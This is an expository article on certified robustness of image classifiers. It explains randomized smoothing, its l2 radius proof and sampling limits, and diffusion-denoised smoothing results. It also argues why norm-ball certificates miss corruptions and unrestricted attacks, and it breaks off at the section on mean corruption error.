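# Certified robustness beyond the ℓ2 norm: image corruptions and unrestricted adversarial attacks

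## What an ℓ2 certificate promises and how it is computed

Certified robustness is a branch of machine learning in which researchers prove, rather than only test, that a model's answer stays the same when its input changes within stated limits. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, which take the pixel values of an image and return one label from a fixed list. Nearly all current image classifiers are neural networks. The usual test datasets are CIFAR-10, which has labelled images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has labelled photographs in a thousand classes. Most networks take in ImageNet photographs at 224 by 224 pixels.

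The field grew out of a weakness that Battista Biggio and colleagues and, independently, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found around 2013. They showed that one can take a picture that a classifier labels correctly, change its pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and get a wrong label. A picture changed in this way is called an *adversarial example*. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on one family of certified networks, explains that these harmful changes are easy to compute but rare among random changes, unless the random changes are large. A classifier can therefore do well on ordinary noisy pictures and still fail against someone who searches for harmful changes.

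### Which changes count

A claim of robustness means little without a *threat model*, the set of changes the claim covers. Nearly all certified image classifiers use a threat model based on the size of the difference δ between the changed image and the original image x, measured with an ℓp norm. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single value. The ℓp ball of radius r around x is the set of all images within distance r of x.

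An ℓ2 limit bounds the overall size of a change, which an attacker may concentrate in a few pixels or spread over many. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), a radius of 1.0, measured with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, allows changing one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, ten pixels by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8. An ImageNet input holds 150,528 colour values, and brightening every one of them by a single level already gives a δ of length 1.5. Most fog, blur and rotation therefore lies far outside the balls for which proofs exist, as do attacks that recolour or re-render a picture.

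### Tested robustness and proved robustness

A classifier f is robust at x with radius r if it returns the same label for every image in the ball of radius r around x. The two ways to estimate how often this holds err in opposite directions.

One way to estimate robustness is to run a search algorithm that looks for a label-changing δ within the ball around each test image. The fraction of images that the network still labels correctly is the *empirical robust accuracy*. This is only an upper bound on the true robustness, because a better search may find adversarial examples that a weaker one missed. The most successful defence evaluated this way is adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. Ideally, it would train on the worst δ in each ball, but no practical algorithm finds that δ reliably, so the network learns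 from approximations and has no guarantee of robustness. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2019 that stronger attacks had broken most of the heuristic defences published up to then, and called this a cat-and-mouse game.

The other way is to prove that the label is constant over the whole ball. Such a proof is called a *certificate*, and the largest radius for which it goes through is the *certified radius* at that image. *Certified accuracy* at radius r is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. It can only understate the true robust accuracy, because a label may be stable where the proof method fails to show it. If attacks defeat the classifier on 40 of 100 test images and proofs cover 45, the true robust accuracy on those 100 images is between 45% and 60%.

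A model can also have either robustness or provability without the other, and Brau and colleagues give an example of each case. A network trained with heavy data augmentation may be very hard to fool even though there is no way to prove it. A linear classifier always has a certificate, because the distance to its decision boundary has an exact formula, but the certified radii are tiny if the boundary runs close to the data.

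A certificate also doesn't show that the predicted label is correct. If the classifier confidently labels a dog as a cat, the certificate shows that it will classify every image in the ball as a cat. Certified accuracy therefore counts only test images whose predicted label is both certified and correct. In use, where nobody knows the correct label beforehand, the certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays the same within the ball.

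### Randomized smoothing

Direct proofs about a large neural network's decision boundary are usually infeasible. *Randomized smoothing* avoids this problem by building a different classifier around the network and proving a guarantee for that classifier. Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues introduced the method as a certified defence, using a proof based on differential privacy, a theory of how much one record can influence a published statistic. Bai Li and colleagues then improved the guarantee, and Cohen and colleagues found the best possible one.

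A *smoothed classifier* g can be built from any classifier f, called the *base classifier*. To label an image x, g makes many noisy copies of x, runs f on each, and returns the label that f gives most often. Each copy has Gaussian noise added, which means that every pixel value is shifted by an independent random number drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. In symbols, g(x) is the class c that maximises P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε is the noise.

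Suppose that f returns the winning class on a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p greater than one half. Then g returns the same class for every image within ℓ2 distance

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

of x. Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ turns that around: Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) about 2.33. The radius is large when the noise is strong and the vote is lopsided.

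A slightly sharper version also uses the share of the runner-up class, p_B, and gives R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). Most implementations set p_B to its largest possible value, 1 − p, which gives the simple formula again. This reduces the radius only a little when one class takes nearly all the votes, but much more when the remaining votes are scattered. With σ = 0.5, a winner at 60% and a runner-up at 10%, the sharper formula gives a radius of 0.38 and the simple one 0.13.

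### Why the radius holds

The proof needs no assumptions about the base classifier f, which can be a network of any size and design, with arbitrarily jagged decision regions.

The noisy copies of x form a cloud around x. For a fixed change δ, the noisy copies of x + δ form the same cloud shifted by δ. We know only that f returns the winning class, say "dog", on a share p of the first cloud. The proof has to show that f still returns "dog" on more than half of the shifted cloud.

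Suppose an opponent can redraw the decision regions of f at will, as long as "dog" keeps its share p of the original cloud, and wants "dog" to be as rare as possible in the shifted cloud. The opponent should assign "dog" to points with high probability density in the original cloud and low density in the shifted one. To do this, the opponent ranks all points in image space by the ratio of shifted density to original density, then labels them "dog" from the lowest ratio upwards until they make up a share p of the original cloud. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result from hypothesis testing, shows that this greedy choice is optimal. In hypothesis testing, the same ranking gives the best test for telling two distributions apart.

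For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, the ratio at a point depends only on how far the point lies from x in the direction of δ. Ranking points by the ratio therefore sorts them along that direction, and the opponent's "dog" region is a half-space, meaning everything on the near side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The worst base classifier for this δ is thus a linear one.

What remains is arithmetic in one dimension. Measured along δ, the original cloud is a bell curve of width σ centred at 0. For a share p of it to lie behind the cut, the cut must sit at σΦ⁻¹(p). The shifted cloud is the same bell curve centred at ‖δ‖, the length of δ, and the share of it behind the cut is

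Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This share exceeds one half exactly when the centre of the shifted cloud is still behind the cut, which means ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other base classifier with the same p leaves "dog" with at least this share of the vote, so the radius holds for all of them.

The argument also shows that the formula cannot be improved without knowing more about f. For any δ longer than R, the half-space classifier is consistent with the observed vote, but its smoothed version changes its answer at x + δ. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the set of changes one can certify from the vote alone under Gaussian noise is exactly an ℓ2 ball. The ball's shape comes from the noise, not from a description of what a camera or an attacker does. Lecuyer and colleagues had already obtained an ℓ1 guarantee, in which the size of a change is the sum of the absolute pixel changes, by drawing the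 noise from a Laplace distribution instead. This freedom to choose the noise later allowed researchers to randomise the parameters of a transformation, such as an angle, instead of the pixels.

### A worked example

If σ = 0.5 and the base classifier returns "dog" on 99% of noisy copies, then R = 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. After a change of length 1.0, "dog" keeps at least Φ(2.326 − 2), or about 63%, of the vote, which is still a majority. This worst-case share falls to one half at length 1.16 and to 25% at length 1.5. At 1.5 the proof no longer guarantees "dog", though the actual network may well still return it.

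The radius grows slowly with the vote share, from 0.64 at 90% to 1.55 at 99.9%. The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. At σ = 0.5, a typical noise vector on an ImageNet input has length σ√150,528, or about 194, which is more than 160 times the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues describe the large random changes as drowning out the small adversarial one.

Image resolution affects the radius that can be certified, although it does not appear in the formula. A higher-resolution image of the same scene tolerates stronger noise before its content disappears, because neighbouring pixels carry similar information and the noise averages out over them. This allows a larger σ and therefore a larger certified radius. However, the same visible change has a larger ℓ2 norm when it spans more pixels, so a given radius covers smaller visible changes on a large image than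 on a small one.

### Estimating the vote, and the ceiling on the radius

No one can compute p exactly for a neural network. The certification procedure of Cohen and colleagues estimates it by sampling and builds the sampling error into the guarantee:

1. Draw a small batch of noisy copies, typically 100, and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Draw a new and much larger batch, typically 10,000 or 100,000, and count how many copies receive the candidate label.
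3. From that count, compute a lower bound on p that fails with probability at most α, usually 0.001.
4. If the lower bound exceeds one half, return the label together with the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain, that is, return no answer.

Separate batches matter because a label chosen for winning a batch tends to be overrepresented in that batch. The standard tool for the third step is the Clopper–Pearson bound. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) writes it as the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, where k of the n copies received the candidate label.

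In the example above, 99,000 votes out of 100,000 give a lower bound of about 0.989 rather than 0.99, and the radius shrinks from 1.16 to just under 1.15. With 990 votes out of 1,000, the lower bound is about 0.976 and the radius about 0.99. The guarantee is probabilistic only because the votes are a random sample. At α = 0.001, an unlucky sample will produce a wrong certificate at most about once in a thousand runs. A correct certificate rules out every adversarial example inside the ball.

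Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified. Suppose that f returns "dog" for every image, so that the true radius is infinite. After n unanimous votes, the best lower bound on p with failure probability α is α^(1/n). With 100,000 votes and α = 0.001, this bound is 0.99993, which gives a certified radius of about 3.8σ. The limit is 3.2σ with 10,000 votes and only about 4.3σ with a million. For σ = 0.25 and 100,000 votes, no image can have a certified radius above 0.95, however easy it is to classify. In plots of certified accuracy against radius, each curve declines gradually and then drops to zero at this limit.

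A larger σ raises the largest radius that can be certified, but the noise also hides more of the image, which lowers accuracy. In the ImageNet experiments of Cohen and colleagues, the best σ for radius 0.5 was 0.25, which certified 49% of test images and gave 67% accuracy on unaltered images. For radius 1.0, the best σ was 0.5, and these figures were 37% and 57%. For radius 3.0, the best σ was 1.0, and they were 12% and 44%.

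### Removing the noise before classifying

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the certified radius is useful only if the base classifier is accurate on noisy images. A network trained on clean photographs often misclassifies noisy ones, and its predictions for noisy copies of the same image are spread across many classes. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their networks on noisy images, with the same σ as in certification. Others refined the training over the next three years, and the best certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 rose from 49% to 57%.

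In 2020, Hadi Salman and colleagues proposed denoised smoothing, which leaves the classifier unchanged and puts a denoiser in front of it, a second network that removes the noise. The denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier, so the same proof applies. With the denoisers Salman's team trained for this purpose, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 reached only 33%.

The idea succeeded when better denoisers were developed for image generation. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns by removing Gaussian noise from pictures at many noise levels, which are numbered as timesteps. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) combined a published diffusion model with a published classifier, without training either further, as follows.

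At timestep t, a diffusion model takes as input a picture scaled down by √α_t and mixed with noise of variance 1 − α_t, where α_t falls from near 1 to near 0 as t increases. (This α_t is unrelated to the failure probability.) Smoothing adds noise of standard deviation σ without scaling the picture. To match the model's input, one picks the timestep at which σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t and multiplies the noisy picture by √α_t. For σ = 1, α_t is one half. The diffusion model then estimates the clean picture in one pass, and the classifier labels the estimate. Repeating this with fresh noise gives the vote that determines the radius. The diffusion model works with pixel values from −1 to 1, so Carlini and colleagues halve the radius to express it on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

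When a diffusion model generates pictures from scratch, it removes noise in hundreds of small steps because this makes the pictures look better. For certification, Carlini and colleagues found that a single step works better because classifiers are more accurate on the resulting pictures. They hypothesize that the noisy picture already contains all the available information about the original. Each further step would then add a little new noise and require the diffusion model to choose what to fill in, so that it does part of the classification. Using a single step also limits the computation needed for thousands of votes.

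On ImageNet, the combination certified 71.1% of test images at radius 0.5, 14 percentage points above the previous best, and 54.3% at radius 1.0. At radius 3.0 it certified only 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for an earlier method without a denoiser. Some of the gain at small radii came from the classifier rather than the denoising. The classifier has 305 million parameters, was trained with extra data, and is 88.6% accurate on clean images.

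### The record since 2022

Later work has mostly focused on the denoiser's mistakes. Under strong noise, a diffusion model sometimes produces a picture of a different object. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, call these results hallucinations and argue that training a classifier to give them the original label is harmful because the original object is gone. They instead fine-tune the classifier only on denoised images that it still classifies correctly. They updated about 1% of its parameters and obtained certified accuracy of 71.9% at radius 0.5 and 39.4% at radius 2.0.

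Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, take the opposite approach to the same problem. They show that the denoised image equals the original plus σ times the error in the denoiser's estimate of the noise, so the classifier's inputs drift further from its training data as σ grows. They search for the noise that produces the most misleading denoised images and train the classifier on those images. Their certified accuracy on ImageNet, 74% at radius 0.5 and 64% at radius 1.0, is the highest among the methods compared here.

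In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) train a single network, with no separate denoiser, to represent a clean image and its noisy versions similarly. They then train it to classify from these representations in one pass. It certifies 64.0% at radius 0.5 with a fraction of the computation the diffusion pipeline needs to run. For comparison, they reran Carlini and colleagues' method with a smaller classifier (81.35% accuracy on clean images) and got 61.0% at radius 0.5 and 41.4% at radius 1.0. These results are 10 and 13 points below the original ones for the same certification method, so published figures partly reflect which classifier a group could start from.

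| Method | Year | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Test images | Votes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 2019 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 500 | 100,000 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 2022 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Jang and colleagues | 2024 | 71.9% | 60.1% | 39.4% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Lei and colleagues | 2025 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | 500 | 100,000 |
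| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 2025 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 100 | 10,000 |

Each entry in the table is the best result over several noise levels, so the figures in a row may come from different classifiers. The test samples are small because certification is slow. With 100 images, a score of 74% has a margin of error of roughly nine points either way, so the lead of Hedayatnia and colleagues over Jang and colleagues at radius 0.5 may be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that certified accuracy at radius 0.5 has hardly moved since 2022, while at radius 2.0 it has risen from about 30% to about 40%.

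Research in 2026 has focused more on speed than on higher scores. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) describes a method that uses no diffusion model and runs 9 to 12 times faster than the diffusion pipelines. On ImageNet it beats the methods in its comparison except those that use diffusion. Lin and colleagues replace most of the network runs with draws from a simple distribution, which they fit to a linear approximation of the network around x. Their statistical bound covers the error in sampling from that distribution but not the gap between the approximation and the real network, so their radii do not belong in the same table as the others.

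### Certificates without sampling

Deterministic methods give certificates with no failure probability. Exact verification encodes the network and the ball as a system of constraints and uses a solver to check whether any point in the ball changes the label. For networks built from the common ReLU unit, which passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero, this problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. Bound propagation needs less computation. It computes, layer by layer, an enclosure that is certain to contain every value the network can reach from inputs in the ball. If the lowest possible score for the winning class in the final enclosure exceeds the highest possible score for every other class, the label is certified. The enclosures also include values the network cannot reach, and this excess builds up with depth. When Cohen and colleagues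 surveyed these methods in 2019, none had worked on a network large enough for ImageNet.

A Lipschitz network can certify a prediction with one ordinary run. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Suppose a network's class scores have constant L in the ℓ2 norm, and the top score leads the next by a margin M. The gap between two scores can shrink by at most √2·L times the change in the input, so the label cannot change within a radius of M/(√2·L). With L = 1 and M = 1, that radius is about 0.71.

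Every layer must then have a small, known Lipschitz constant, because the constants multiply, and in a standard network their product is so large that the certified radius is close to zero. Designers therefore build layers from orthogonal matrices, which preserve length, and train the network to produce wide margins. The need for small constants rules out some of the most useful components, such as the attention layer in transformers, which has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

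Smoothing relies on the same principle. Averaging any base classifier's predictions over Gaussian noise ensures that Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. The top class keeps its majority until Φ⁻¹(p) falls to zero, which takes a distance of at least σΦ⁻¹(p), the certified radius once more. The network itself can stay unconstrained, which is still a large advantage on ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled a Lipschitz network to two billion parameters and certified 41.2% of ImageNet images at a radius of 36/255, about 0.14. At radius 1.0 it certified 22.4%, eight points more than earlier Lipschitz networks, while the best smoothed classifiers certify 60% or more.

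## Why robustness inside a norm ball is called a bare minimum

The best smoothed classifiers certify roughly three quarters of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5. Jeong and Shin (2023), who build such classifiers, write in the broader impact statement of *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* that adversarial robustness is still "a bare minimum requirement for reliable deep learning". In the same statement, they count adversarial robustness among the central parts of AI safety research and call for work on other parts, such as monitoring and alignment.

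Two earlier papers from the same group, at the South Korean university KAIST, are more specific about what is missing. Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, describe a gap between the guarantee that smoothing gives in theory and the robustness it gives in practice. They cite, among other work, an attack by Anand Bhattad and colleagues that alters a picture's colours and textures. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2021), in *SmoothMix*, call robustness an essential requirement for AI safety but say current defences, including smoothing, are not ready for *unrestricted attacks*, which may change an image by any amount as long as people still see the original class. Both papers warn that misusing these defences could give practitioners a false sense of security.

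Jeong, Kim and Shin (2022), in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, tested smoothed classifiers on images corrupted by fog, blur and similar effects, and hoped that their method would help with unfamiliar inputs more generally. They did not discuss unrestricted attacks. The idea that certificates leave out both corruptions and unrestricted attacks therefore combines remarks from different papers.

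These remarks are judgements, mostly from closing statements, and no experiment in the papers tests them directly. They deserve some weight because the researchers who made them had good reason to praise certificates. Calling robustness inside the ball a "bare minimum" implies both that a reliable classifier needs it, which is the harder claim to defend, and that the classifier needs much more.

### Who needs robustness to tiny changes

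Nicholas Carlini and colleagues gave the usual argument for the first claim in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 guide to testing defences. They argued that a model that fails on tiny pixel changes will almost surely fail under broader threat models too.

A classifier that withstands an unrestricted attacker must also be robust inside a small norm ball, and this follows almost by logic alone. The attacker may make any change that leaves the class recognisable, and a change of length 0.5 hardly ever turns one object into another. An adversarial example inside a ball of that radius is therefore almost always a successful unrestricted attack too.

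The bare-minimum argument fails for corruptions such as fog. A foggy version of an image lies far outside the norm ball, and the set of foggy versions contains almost none of the images that an attacker would find by searching the ball. A network can therefore fail at the worst point in the ball and still do well on average in fog. In Jeong and Shin's 2023 experiments, an ordinary classifier with no certificate was 93.4% accurate on a corrupted version of CIFAR-10. Their smoothed classifiers reached at most 89.4%, even with the ordinary classifier's predictions used wherever they abstained.

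Certificates and corruptions are still connected, because a large certified radius requires good average performance under one corruption, Gaussian noise. In 2020 Jeong and Shin took this as a link between certified robustness and corruption robustness in general. The proof does not show whether good performance under Gaussian noise carries over to fog or blur, which has to be tested by experiment.

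Training for robustness can also reduce accuracy. Jeong and colleagues (2022) cite a standard network whose accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.8% to 63.9% after adversarial training against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255, or four brightness levels. Someone who runs a classifier that no one attacks would lose this accuracy in exchange for protection against an event that practically never happens by chance.

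### How little fits inside the ball

An ℓ2 certificate can fail to cover a change that hardly anyone could see. Brightening a whole ImageNet input by one 8-bit level moves it an ℓ2 distance of √150,528/255, or about 1.52. This is about three times 0.5, the radius at which researchers most often compare certified classifiers on ImageNet. A certificate at that radius covers a uniform shift of only a third of a level, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store.

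In the same way, the ℓ2 length of any change is 388 times the root-mean-square change per value, a kind of average that gives large changes more weight. A ball of radius 0.5 therefore contains only images whose root-mean-square difference from the original is at most a third of a level, and a ball of radius 3.0 only those within two levels. Blurring or rotating a photograph typically changes the values along its edges by dozens of levels.

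More noise would give larger radii, but certifying against a uniform brightness shift would take far too much. With 100,000 votes, the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. The table shows the smallest σ at which, under this limit, smoothing could certify even one image against such a shift. σ is measured on a scale where 1.0 is the full range from black to white.

| Brightness shift | ℓ2 length at 224 by 224 pixels | Smallest σ |
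|---|---|---|
| 1 level | 1.52 | 0.4 |
| 2 levels | 3.04 | 0.8 |
| 10 levels | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| 25 levels | 38.0 | 10 |

Researchers seldom use a σ above 1.0 on ImageNet, because accuracy is already poor at 1.0. A passing cloud shifts a photograph's brightness by about ten levels, and most networks handle this easily, but there is no way to prove it with pixel noise. A given radius covers a larger shift on CIFAR-10, because an image has only 3,072 values. A one-level shift has length 0.22 there, so a certificate at radius 0.5 covers a shift of two levels.

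Researchers would not want to certify much larger balls even if they could. A ball of radius about 38 covers a brightness shift of 25 levels, but it also covers repainting a patch of 22 by 22 pixels from black to white (a change of length 38.1). On a photograph of a speed-limit sign, that could turn a 3 into an 8. A classifier that is robust on the whole ball would have to give both signs the same label.

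In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues studied this problem in the form of *invariance attacks*, which change what a picture shows while staying inside the ball. They found that training a network to be robust at one fixed radius for all images can make it more vulnerable to these attacks. Jeong and Shin point out in their 2023 paper that it is unclear whether smoothed classifiers must share this weakness, since their radius varies by image.

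### Certificates for wrong answers

Even inside the ball, a certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same, and the answer may be wrong. In 2023 Jeong and Shin tested the diffusion pipeline of Carlini and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0 and found that the classifier was wrong on 51.4% of test images. On 43.8% no class won more than half of the votes, so the certification procedure would abstain. On the other 7.6% a wrong class won more than half, which is enough for a certificate. Jeong and Shin attribute part of the problem to the denoiser, which may have learned to rely on misleading cues such as the background and so repeatedly restore a very noisy image as the wrong object.

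Their own method runs several smoothed classifiers in turn, from the strongest noise to the weakest, and accepts the first answer that wins more than half of the votes. This reduced the total error from 51.4% to 19.5%. But each additional classifier gives a wrong class another chance to win a majority, and the share of images with a confident wrong answer rose from 7.6% to 14.5%. The version with the largest average certified radius had the highest share, 16.8%. Average certified radius is a common score in this field, but it counts a wrong answer as a radius of zero, the same as an abstention, so a method can improve its score while making more confident mistakes.

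*SmoothMix* (Jeong et al.) smoothed a CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 0.5 and searched further from the original image for changes that would mislead it. On unaltered test images, the correct class received 66.4% of the votes on average and the strongest wrong class 24.2%. After changes of length up to 5, these figures were 10.7% and 82.0%. By the radius formula, a vote share of 66.4% gives a radius of 0.21 and one of 82.0% gives 0.46, so the typical misled answer has more than twice the certified radius of the typical correct one. Some of these answers were arguably right, because the altered image now looked like another class. In other cases, the change had only removed details that identified the object, but the classifier was still confident.

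A classifier that gives the same answer for every input is perfectly robust but useless. Jeong and Shin came close to this in 2020 with a training method that rewards the base classifier for giving consistent predictions on noisy copies of an image. When they made the reward very strong on a dataset of handwritten digits, the smoothed classifier often had the largest possible certified radius on every input, while its accuracy was no better than guessing. Measuring certified accuracy on a test set would expose such a classifier, but once a system is in use, people may take a large radius as a sign that the answer is right.

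### Whether another norm would help

The ℓ2 norm handles brightness badly. A possible alternative is the ℓ∞ norm, under which a brightness shift of ten levels has size 10/255 at any image resolution.

Smoothing can give ℓ∞ certificates, but their size shrinks as resolution grows. An ℓ∞ ball of radius r fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius r√d, where d is the number of values in the image. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ radius of two intensity levels (2/255) corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 0.43. The best classifier in the 2022 comparison by Jeong and colleagues certified 61.4% of test images at this size, about what its ℓ2 results would suggest. On ImageNet, the same ℓ∞ radius corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 3.04, and their method certified only 20% of images at radius 3.0.

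A better choice of noise cannot remove this obstacle. Avrim Blum and colleagues proved in 2020 that if a noise distribution certifies radius r in an ℓp norm with p above 2, for every possible base classifier, then its variance on nearly all pixels must grow at least in proportion to

r² · d^(1 − 2/p).

The exponent approaches zero as p approaches 2, so in the ℓ2 norm the required noise variance does not depend on the number of pixels. For ℓ∞ the exponent is one, and the variance must grow with the number of pixels. On a large photograph the noise then hides the picture. The result applies only to guarantees that hold for every base classifier, so bound propagation, which analyses one particular network, avoids it but scales poorly.

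Robustness in one norm can also conflict with robustness in another. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh proved this for a simple artificial dataset. Each example has one strong feature, which usually equals the label, and many weak features, each only slightly correlated with the label. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature a little, which is enough to reverse all the weak ones, so a classifier that withstands this attacker has to rely on the strong feature. An ℓ1 attacker is limited in the total change it can make, but can use all of it to reverse the strong feature, so a classifier that withstands this attacker has to rely on the weak features. No classifier can therefore withstand both. Tramèr and Boneh found milder conflicts in networks trained on real images, where none of the networks they trained against several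 attacks at once was as robust to each attack as a network trained against that attack alone.

Despite these conflicts, a network can have some protection in several norms. Enyi Jiang and Gagandeep Singh developed CURE, which trains a network for deterministic ℓ2 and ℓ∞ certificates together. It certified a larger share of test images in both norms than methods that train for one norm. Its networks were also more robust to geometric changes not used in training. The tests used small images, and the largest dataset was Tiny ImageNet, whose images are 64 by 64 pixels. The gain on geometric changes is encouraging, but ℓ2 and ℓ∞ certificates together still do not guarantee robustness to rotation.

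No ℓp ball of a useful size contains a rotation of a detailed picture. Moving a black line on a white page by its own width turns some pixels from white to black, which is already the largest possible ℓ∞ change. An ℓ∞ ball that included this change would be too large to be useful. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, every picture is within ℓ∞ distance 0.5 of the same plain grey image, so a classifier that is robust at that radius on all pictures must give them all the same label.

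### Measuring the direction of a change

All these norms measure how large a change is, so brightening a speed-limit sign and changing its number count as equally threatening under them if the two changes have the same length. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025), Ramchandran Muthukumar and colleagues proposed a measure that depends on the direction of the change (anisotropy) and on the image it starts from (locality).

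One measure of threat uses training images of other classes to find *unsafe directions* for a given image, in which a large enough change would alter its true class. The threat of a change is how far it moves the image along the unsafe direction it matches best. Brightening a whole photograph can change it a lot without moving it towards another class, so the threat is small. Repainting a 3 as an 8 on a sign moves the image almost straight towards pictures of the other sign, so the threat is large. In tests on ImageNet, noise, blur and compression had low threat even when their ℓp norms were large, while changes that altered the true class had high threat.

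This describes what a classifier should tolerate more sensibly than a ball does. However, it depends on the training images, and may miss a harmful change if no training image lies in that direction. It also doesn't prove that a classifier gives the same answer for every low-threat change, and ordinary smoothing is poorly suited to proving this. The proof for smoothing requires the noise distributions around the original and changed images to have the same shape. If the noise is adapted to each image, the shapes differ and the usual formula no longer holds.

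Several groups have tried a simple version of such adaptation, in which only the strength of the noise depends on the image. Jeong and colleagues analysed the idea in *SmoothMix* and concluded that it stops working as the number of pixels grows. In 2023 Jeong and Shin reported that later work had found the certificates from such schemes to be invalid.

### The case against norm balls and the case for them

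In 2018, Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that most papers on defences study an abstract game with no clear connection to a real security problem. The norm ball is in some ways too weak a threat model, because real attackers rarely need their changes to be invisible. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. An attacker may not need to alter anything if the classifier makes mistakes on ordinary pictures, since they can pick out pictures it gets wrong.

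In other ways the norm ball assumes too strong an attacker, one who can set every pixel value exactly. Someone uploading a file can do this, but a person who puts a sticker on a road sign has much less control, because distance, lighting and the camera all alter the result. Where there is no attacker, a guarantee about the worst point in the ball covers a case that hardly ever occurs.

Ravi Mangal and colleagues defended the norm ball in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023). They have a stake in the answer, since one of them, Matt Fredrikson, is also an author of *LipNeXt*. They argue that ℓp robustness is a minimal requirement for models in security-critical uses and a foundation for other kinds of robustness, and that certificates end the contest between new defences and new attacks. A guarantee for all images that mean the same thing to a person might be preferable, but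 proving it would require a formal definition of that set, which no one can write down.

The two sides disagree less than it seems. By calling ℓp robustness minimal, Mangal and colleagues concede that the ball is too weak to describe everything an attacker might do. Their claim that it is a requirement holds where an attacker can edit pixels, for example on a website that filters uploaded pictures. It does not hold for a camera in bad weather, where the objection that the ball is too strong stands. Certificates rule out successful attacks inside the ball, but an attacker can leave it by recolouring the picture.

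It is harder to judge whether norm-ball robustness is a foundation for broader robustness. An ℓ2 certificate does not guarantee robustness to fog or rotation, so the guarantee itself is a poor foundation. The method of proof is more promising, because randomized smoothing does not require the noise to be added to the pixels.

The argument about definitions is the strongest part of the defence, but it applies to fewer cases than it first appears to. It does apply to the set of all pictures in which people still see a stop sign, which has no formula because it depends on what people see. But researchers can write a formula for every rotation of a picture by up to ten degrees, once they choose how to fill in the pixels that fall between the old grid points. They can then try to prove robustness to rotations without first defining when two pictures mean the same thing.

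## How corruption robustness is measured and trained for

*Common corruptions* are changes such as fog, blur and sensor noise that degrade photographs without any attacker. Most of them lie outside the norm balls that certificates cover. Researchers usually measure robustness to them by applying artificial corruptions to test images and counting how often a classifier still gives the right label. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced the standard test sets, ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*.

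### Making the corrupted images

Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote programs that imitate 15 types of corruption and ran them on the validation images of ImageNet.

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light), impulse noise (as from bit errors) |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
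| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each program has five severity levels, so ImageNet-C contains 75 corrupted versions of every image. Where possible, the programs also vary the corruption at random within a level, for example by giving every image its own fog cloud. CIFAR-10-C applies the same corruptions and levels to the CIFAR-10 test images. Hendrycks and Dietterich also supplied one extra corruption per group, and some later papers average over all 19.

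These images are for testing only. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the benchmark's corruptions because a network trained on simulated fog may do well on simulated fog and still be unprepared for anything new. The highest severity, 5, can be too harsh to be a useful test. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit a network's internal representation of an image, omits it because the corruption often hides the object.

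### Mean corruption error

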